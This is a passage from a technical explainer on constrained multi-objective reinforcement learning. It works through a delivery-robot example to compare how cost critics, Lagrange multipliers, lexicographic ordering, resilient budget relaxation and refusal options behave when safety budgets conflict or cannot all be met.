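A tester only has to estimate how often collisions happen, but a cost critic has to learn which actions lead to them. A critic trained on data with no collisions can fit that data perfectly by predicting zero collision cost everywhere.

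*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of what can happen when a cost model misses a harm. An agent chooses once between a safe action, with no reward and no harm, and an unsafe action, with a reward of 1 and a harm of 1. The budget is zero. The agent's cost model was never trained on examples of the harm, so it predicts zero harm for both actions and the agent chooses the unsafe one. The real harm raises the Lagrange multiplier at every update, but the penalty is the multiplier times the predicted harm, so it stays at zero and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

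A separate budget lets the designer detect this failure, because the collision multiplier rises while the collision rate stays the same. But the budget doesn't show which action to avoid. Objective Suppression doesn't show this either, and it also hides the failure, because the collision term vanishes when the collision critic predicts zero and there is no multiplier to rise. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2018 that constrained reinforcement learning had addressed problems in which costs occur frequently.

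A critic trained on many failures may still detect danger too late. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) trained critics on recorded highway driving. Each unsafe recording stopped when the car came too close to another vehicle, and only that last step had a cost. The critic predicted almost no harm in states where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

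Gelo and colleagues spread the cost of a violation over the earlier steps. A second network estimates after each step whether the drive will end in a violation, and each increase in its estimate becomes the cost of that step. If the estimates in an unsafe drive are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the first three costs are 0.1, 0 and 0.3. The last is 0.6, which includes a correction of 0.1 to make the total exactly 1, so an undiscounted budget keeps its meaning. They report that this reduced violations about fivefold on highway driving and a robot-arm task.

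Their recordings contained many violations because the policies that produced them ignored safety. If a car met a budget of one collision per 1,000 drives, 5,000 of its drives would include about five collisions to learn from. They tested only one constraint and left open how to balance several if each harm has its own redistributed cost.

Near misses are more common than collisions, so a separate budget for them would give the critic more to learn from. But a car could meet that budget and still hit a pedestrian behind a van, if the pedestrian wasn't close enough to count as a near miss until it was too late to stop.

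## When no policy can meet every budget

The Duckietown car with continuous actions had 2.5 times as many collisions as its budget allowed. Longer training might have fixed this, or perhaps no policy could meet both of its budgets. A problem is infeasible if no policy meets every budget. The delivery robot's problem becomes infeasible when the operator closes route A, the wide aisle.

Two routes remain. Per 1,000 trips, route B causes 200 scuffs and no collisions with people, while route C causes 10 scuffs and 2 collisions. The budgets are still 100 scuffs and 0.1 collisions. If the robot takes route C on a fraction c of its trips and route B on the rest, then

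J_R = 8 + 2c,

J_1 = 200 − 190c (scuffs),

J_2 = 2c (collisions).

Route B alone meets the collision budget, and route C alone meets the scuff budget. No mix meets both, because the scuff budget requires c to be at least 0.526 and the collision budget requires c to be at most 0.05. Even if the robot uses its whole collision budget, it makes 190.5 scuffs.

An aggregated cost with equal weights hides this conflict. Route C has an aggregated cost of 12 against a limit of 100.1, so the robot takes it on every trip, as it did when route A was open. The trained policy stays well within the limit, with 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, and the operator gets no sign that closing the aisle has made it impossible to meet every budget.

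### Proving that no mix works

When the transition probabilities are known, a linear programme solver either returns a policy that meets every budget or reports that none exists. *Beyond Hard Constraints* gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal under a cost budget, and each move goes in the intended direction only with some probability. When that probability was too low, the solver found no solution, so the graph of results has gaps at those values.

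For the delivery robot, a weighted sum gives a proof, short enough to check by hand, that no policy can meet both budgets. Any policy that meets the separate budgets also meets every aggregated constraint with D = Σ w_i d_i, so if no policy can meet one of those aggregated constraints, none can meet the separate budgets. With a weight of 1 for each scuff and 100 for each collision, route B has a weighted cost of 200 and route C has 10 + 2 × 100 = 210, so every mix costs at least 200. The limit is 100 + 100 × 0.1 = 110, so no mix can meet both budgets.

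Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities, guarantees that weights of this kind exist for every infeasible finite problem. Here, any collision weight between about 47 and 1,000 proves infeasibility. The strongest proof uses a weight of 95, which gives both routes a weighted cost of 200 against a limit of 109.5. The operator would therefore have to multiply both budgets by at least 200/109.5, or about 1.83, before any mix could meet them. Equal weights don't prove infeasibility, because route C easily meets the combined constraint they produce.

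The proof requires the lowest aggregated cost that any policy can reach. If the transition probabilities are unknown, a designer can estimate this cost by training a second agent to minimise J_1 + 100J_2 and ignore the reward. A result of 110 would not settle whether any policy can meet every budget. If the agent's cost stays at 200, that is evidence that no policy can, but better training might still find one with a lower cost.

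### Multipliers that keep rising

Lagrangian training gives a less certain warning. Take the step sizes that worked while route A was open, 0.00005 for scuffs and 0.5 for collisions. In every batch, J_1 + 100J_2 exceeds 110 by at least 90, so the quantity

20,000λ_1 + 200λ_2

rises by at least 90 per batch, whichever route the robot takes. (The coefficients are the weights divided by the step sizes.) The multipliers therefore grow without limit.

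The robot alternates between the two routes. If it always takes the best route under the current multipliers, it uses route C in about 28% of batches and averages 148 scuffs and 0.55 collisions, which breaks both budgets. These averages depend on the step sizes. A larger step for collisions would reduce collisions and increase scuffs, so a setting that the designer chose to make training stable also affects how many people the robot hits.

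Capping the multipliers stops their growth but doesn't solve the problem. If both are capped at 100, the collision multiplier reaches its cap. The scuff multiplier then settles near 1.04, where the two routes are equally attractive, and the long-run average is about 100 scuffs and 1.05 collisions. To protect the collision budget, the collision cap has to be more than 95 times the scuff cap.

A rising multiplier doesn't prove that a problem is infeasible. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) points out that an agent typically breaks its constraint at the start of training because it hasn't yet learned the task, so the multiplier also rises during that period. A delivery robot that hasn't discovered the wide aisle produces the same costs and multipliers as one whose wide aisle is closed.

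The size of the multipliers gives a rough test. Suppose that some policy leaves at least 10% of each budget unused, and that rewards lie between 0 and 10 per trip. By the bound for strictly feasible policies, the optimal multipliers must then satisfy

100λ_1 + 0.1λ_2 ≤ 10/0.1 = 100.

With route A closed, the left-hand side rises by about 0.26 per batch and passes 100 after roughly 380 batches. The operator then has reason to doubt that any policy can meet the budgets with 10% to spare. However, the multipliers can overshoot their optimal values during training, and the test can't rule out a policy that only just meets the budgets.

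### Policies that may not randomise

If policies must be deterministic, checking whether any policy meets every budget is NP-hard, as the map of cities showed for two constraints. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) cites this result for two or more budgets from his earlier work with Zhu, and adds that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one budget.

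With one budget, feasibility is easy to check, because the designer can find the lowest-cost policy and compare its cost with the budget. A second budget makes this harder. For example, suppose a robot makes five deliveries in a fixed order, and for each one it can take a route that causes some number of scuffs or a route that dents the same number of parcels. The numbers are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each harm has a budget of 15. To meet both budgets, a deterministic policy has to split the five numbers into two groups with equal sums, such as 4 + 5 + 6 and 7 + 8. Doing this for an arbitrary list of numbers is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A randomized policy avoids that problem, because a robot that tosses a fair coin before each delivery averages 15 of each harm.

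McMahan's algorithm finds deterministic policies that are nearly feasible. It adds a budget for future costs to the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a budget for each possible next state, so that the immediate cost plus the expected next budget doesn't exceed the current budget. Rounding the costs keeps the number of combinations manageable. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed. It either correctly reports that the problem is infeasible or returns a policy that earns at least the best feasible reward and exceeds each budget by at most ε.

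A returned policy therefore doesn't show that the original budgets are feasible. The designer also has to base ε on the smallest budget, because an overrun of 0.1 is negligible for scuffs but doubles the delivery robot's collisions. Finer rounding reduces the overrun but takes more computation.

### What each response permits

If the budgets conflict, the robot must exceed at least one of them unless it can do less work. Moving trips from route B to route C removes 95 scuffs for every collision it adds. The rules in the table, except the last, differ in how many trips they move from B to C. The last rule lets the robot refuse trips, earning no reward for them.

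| Response | Share of trips | Reward per trip | Scuffs per 1,000 trips | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, D = 100.1 | all C | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Smallest plain sum of excesses | 47.4% B, 52.6% C | 9.05 | 100 | 1.05 |
| Smallest worst normalised cost | 90.9% B, 9.1% C | 8.18 | 183 | 0.18 |
| Collision budget first, then scuffs | 95% B, 5% C | 8.10 | 190.5 | 0.1 |
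| Fewest collisions possible | all B | 8 | 200 | 0 |
| Refusing trips | 49.75% B, 5% C, 45.25% refused | 4.48 | 100 | 0.1 |

The rule in the second row minimises the total excess over the budgets. It counts one excess scuff as much as one excess collision, so it meets the scuff budget and permits more than ten times the allowed collisions. It has the same fault as the equal-weight sum, even though it starts from separate budgets. Counting each excess collision as more than 95 excess scuffs would reverse the result and keep collisions at 0.1. Dividing each excess by its budget counts a collision as 1,000 scuffs, so it protects the collision budget here.

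Minimising the worst normalised cost puts both harms 83% over budget. It results in about 8 fewer scuffs than putting the collision budget first, but nearly twice as many collisions. This rule counts equal percentage overruns as equally bad. But a budget is the amount of a harm the operator will accept, and the same percentage overrun can have very different consequences for different harms. The rule also can't be applied if a budget is zero, because the ratio J_i/d_i is then undefined.

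### Priority orders

Ranking two harms by priority avoids having to measure them on a common scale. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example of strictly ordered goals. A policy is lexicographically optimal if it maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second, and so on. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

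For the delivery robot, the first reward is minus the number of collisions, the second is minus the number of scuffs, and the third is the delivery reward. With route A closed, the robot takes route B on every trip. With route A open, it takes route A on every trip and earns 5, although a policy within both budgets would earn 6.59. Under a strict order, the robot keeps reducing collisions even after they are within budget. It will accept any number of scuffs and give up any amount of delivery reward to remove a one-in-a-billion collision risk.

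Skalse and colleagues also define a less strict version of the ordering, in which a policy passes stage i if its reward is within ε_i of the best that the remaining policies can reach. A tolerance of 0.1 collisions limits route C to 5% of trips. Minimising scuffs among the remaining policies then gives the 190.5 scuffs in the table.

Because each tolerance is measured from the best attainable level, some policy always passes every stage. Skalse and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety constraints, since the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how safe the agent can be. It also means the method has no fixed limit. If staff began using the narrow aisle and every route caused at least 1 collision per 1,000 trips, the same tolerance would allow 1.1 collisions without a warning. With a budget of 0.1, the designer would find that the problem had become infeasible.

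### Learning a policy that follows the order

Skalse and colleagues give two families of algorithms. The value-based family learns a separate estimate Q_i(s, a) for each reward, the expected future total after taking action a in state s. To choose an action, the agent drops every action whose Q_1 is more than τ below the best. It repeats this on the remaining actions with Q_2 and each later reward in turn, then picks at random from what is left. It occasionally takes a random action to explore. According to Skalse and colleagues, an algorithm that Gábor and colleagues published in 1998 is the special case with τ = 0.

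With route A closed, route C averages 0.002 collisions per trip and route B averages none. If τ is 0.01, the filter keeps both routes in the first round, and the robot picks route C because it causes fewer scuffs. It then averages 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, although collisions have the highest priority. If τ is below 0.002, the robot always takes route B. No value of τ produces the mix with 5% of trips on route C, because the filter keeps or drops each action as a whole.

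Because catastrophes have such a small probability per step, a tolerance τ large enough to absorb estimation errors may also exceed the difference between a safe action and a dangerous one. The main analysis uses the same τ for every reward, and the supplement lets it vary.

In finite problems, the algorithm provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the gap between any two actions' values on any reward. Skalse and colleagues call the condition on τ "quite strong" because the designer usually can't know the gap in advance. Taken literally, the condition also excludes ties, and without ties the first reward alone would determine every choice, so they probably mean the smallest nonzero gap. For larger values of τ, they prove only that the first two rewards each end at most τ/(1 − γ) below their optimal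 values, or 100τ when γ = 0.99.

The second family trains a neural network by following gradients. It improves all the rewards at once but at different speeds, with the highest-priority reward improving fastest. While it improves reward i, it requires every higher-priority reward j to stay above k_j − τ, where k_j is the level reward j has reached in training. Lagrange multipliers enforce these limits, so each update follows a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that change during training. The limits come from levels the policy has already achieved, so they can't be infeasible in the way fixed budgets can. Both families aim for a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during learning.

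### Relaxing each budget at a price

A designer who doesn't want a strict order can let training loosen the budgets and charge for it. In resilient constrained learning, training chooses a policy and an amount u_i to add to each budget:

maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i + u_i for every i,

where the designer supplies h, the cost of relaxing the budgets. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, introduced the idea for other kinds of machine learning. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to constrained Markov decision processes.

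Relaxing budget i by one unit adds about λ_i, the budget's Lagrange multiplier, to the best reward. Further relaxation is worthwhile as long as its marginal cost, ∂h/∂u_i, is lower than λ_i. Ding and colleagues prove that the gain shrinks as a budget gets looser. If the marginal cost rises at the same time, there is a single point where ∂h/∂u_i = λ_i for every budget. Ding and colleagues call this solution a resilient equilibrium.

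For the delivery robot with route A closed, suppose that the designer chooses

h(u) = 5(u_1/100)² + 5(u_2/0.1)²,

so that doubling either budget costs 5 units of reward per trip. The best policy takes route C on 5.5% of trips, with 189.6 scuffs and 0.110 collisions. The marginal costs are 0.001u_1 for scuffs and 1,000u_2 for collisions. With excesses of 89.6 scuffs and 0.0095 collisions, they come to 0.090 and 9.5. At those prices the two routes are equally attractive, so the multipliers have settled at finite values.

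As with an aggregated cost, the designer still has to judge how many scuffs are as bad as a collision and weight the two harms accordingly. With h(u) = u_1² + u_2², which penalizes one extra scuff as much as one extra collision, the robot again makes about 100 scuffs and has 1.05 collisions. Unlike the weights in an aggregated cost, these weights apply only to overruns, so a robot can't make up for extra collisions by staying far below its scuff budget.

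Less obviously, a quadratic cost relaxes budgets even when the original ones are feasible, because the first small overrun adds almost nothing to that cost, while any budget that restricts the reward has a positive multiplier. With route A open and the first h above, the robot makes 116.7 scuffs and has 0.103 collisions, although the policy that earns 6.59 meets both budgets. With h scaled down to a tenth, the robot stops using route A and exceeds the scuff budget by 89% and the collision budget by 18%.

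A cost function that rose steeply from the first unit of overrun would prevent this. For the delivery robot, its initial slopes would have to be at least the multipliers with route A open, which are 1/60 per scuff and 31/12 per collision. The function would then have a kink at zero, but Ding and colleagues define the equilibrium for smooth cost functions.

### Training with relaxed budgets

The relaxation also changes how the multipliers behave. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* works this out for the cost βu²/2, for which the best relaxation is λ/β. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that the slope used to update each multiplier then gains a term −λ/β. In the notation used for Lagrangian training, the update becomes

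λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(J_i − d_i − λ_i/β)).

This term reduces the multiplier λ_i more strongly as λ_i grows. The multiplier stops growing when the excess J_i − d_i equals λ_i/β, even if no policy can meet the original budget.

Ding and colleagues prove similar stability for their problem. They assume that some policy meets some set of relaxed budgets with room to spare, which is easy to satisfy because the budgets can be loosened. This assumption gives the multipliers a finite upper bound. Their simpler algorithm updates the policy, the relaxations and the multipliers together, and its average loss of reward and average violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. A second algorithm takes a trial step, then uses the gradients at that point to make the actual update. Under further assumptions, its latest policy converges, not only the average over training. For both algorithms, "violation"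 means exceeding the relaxed budgets, so a robot can have no violation in this sense and still far exceed the operator's original limits.

The experiments cover three small problems. For a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 actions, Ding and colleagues used h = αu² with α set to 0.03, 0.2 and 1. The second algorithm converged for all three values, while the simpler one converged only for 0.2 and 1. Higher values of α led to less relaxation, as intended.

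The other two problems are based on Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' monitoring task, in which an agent must spend a minimum share of its time in each of two regions and earns reward in a third. Ding and colleagues deliberately set minimums that no policy could meet. In the three-location version, both algorithms relaxed the two requirements by different amounts, depending on how hard each was to satisfy. In a larger grid version, training without relaxation produced a policy that ignored the rewarded region, while the resilient policy divided its time among all three regions and earned more reward.

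These results show that the method can return a sensible compromise for an infeasible problem. Both requirements in the monitoring tasks limit time spent in a region, so using one coefficient α for the two relaxations is reasonable. No test combines minor and catastrophic harms, whose penalties would have to differ by a factor of a thousand. Ding and colleagues leave training from sampled experience and the use of neural networks to future work.

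### A running balance for each harm

Budgets can also come into conflict partway through an episode. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* tracks a remaining balance and permits only actions that the balance can cover. For a single harm, let V*(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can reach from state s, and Q*(s, a) the lowest that any policy can reach after taking action a there. With a balance of δ, an action is safe if Q*(s, a) ≤ δ. After a move to state s′, the new balance is

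δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ.

The slack, δ − V*(s), is the part of the balance that the agent doesn't need for unavoidable future costs. With γ = 1, each action reduces the slack by Q*(s, a) − V*(s), its extra expected cost compared with the safest action. If the starting balance covers the unavoidable cost, at least one action is always safe, and any policy that takes only safe actions meets the expected-cost budget. Requiring every action to be safe can be stricter than necessary when outcomes are random.

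With several harms, the method updates each balance separately "for independent constraints". The paper doesn't define independence or prove that there is always an action every balance can cover. In the closed aisle, no such action exists.

Over a batch of 1,000 trips, the robot can cause as few as 10 scuffs by always taking route C, or as few as zero collisions by always taking route B. Both minimums are within budget, so the starting state passes the test for each harm, with a slack of 90 scuffs and 0.1 collisions. Each trip on route B uses 0.19 of the scuff slack, and each trip on route C uses 0.002 of the collision slack, so the robot can make at most 473 trips on route B and 50 on route C. On trip 524, route B is unsafe because of scuffs and route C because of collisions, so the robot has no safe action.

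One starting test assumes that the robot could take route C for the rest of the batch, and the other assumes that it could take route B. The robot can't do both, so even if each budget can be met on its own, there may be no policy that meets them together.

Updating each balance separately keeps every harm within its budget, as long as the robot always has an action that is safe for all the harms. Any independence assumption therefore has to ensure that such an action exists. One sufficient condition is that a single policy minimises every harm from every state, because its next action is then safe for each of them. This may hold if different parts of an action control different harms, for example if steering affects only collisions and motor power affects only battery use.

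The robot can also run out of jointly safe actions when the problem is feasible. With route A open, it can make 50 trips on route C, 473 on route B and 13 on route A, then have no jointly safe action on trip 537. A plan for the whole batch could avoid this by switching to route A earlier, but the test for individually safe states does not detect the shortage in advance.

The experiments don't cover this case, because they compare one cost with one budget. The method's cost, averaged over runs and budgets, stayed within its limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. In a simulation based on ship records from the Singapore Strait, the rate of close encounters was 26%, compared with 30% for the recorded captains, and the ship reached its goal on 88% of runs.

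### Refusing to act

If the robot may refuse a trip, it no longer reaches a dead end. A refused trip causes neither scuffs nor collisions, so refusing is safe for both harms whatever the balances are. The least unavoidable cost of each harm becomes zero, and the robot can make 497 trips on route B and 50 on route C before it has to refuse the rest. This is the last policy in the table, rounded to whole trips. It meets both budgets and earns 4.48 per trip, a little over half of what the robot earns if it protects only the collision budget.

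Refusal helps only if doing nothing is safe and the operator can tolerate the missed deliveries. A warehouse robot can usually wait at its charging station, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. If the robot carries medicine, refusing a trip may harm someone, so refusals may need their own budget. Suppose the operator allows the robot to refuse at most 30% of trips. With route C limited to 5%, at least 65% must go by route B, for a total of 130.5 scuffs. The problem is infeasible again, and the operator has to accept more damaged shelves, more collisions or more missed deliveries of medicine.

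Recent guarantees about safety during training also start from a known safe fallback. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy their algorithms try meets every expected-cost budget. The algorithms estimate reward optimistically to encourage exploration and estimate cost pessimistically to keep that exploration within the budgets. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the learner knows both the policy and its expected costs.

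Li and colleagues weaken the last part of this assumption in two ways. If the learner knows the policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it must first search for a strictly feasible policy, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. All of these guarantees require a strictly feasible policy to exist, so they don't apply to the delivery robot when route A is closed and it may not refuse. If it may refuse, staying at the charging station is strictly feasible, and the operator knows that staying there causes no scuffs or collisions.

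For driving, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits as the known safe policy. An operator would still have to show that its collision rate is below the budget. If the budget is one collision per 1,000 drives, that takes about 3,000 test drives without a collision before the learning agent's first drive.
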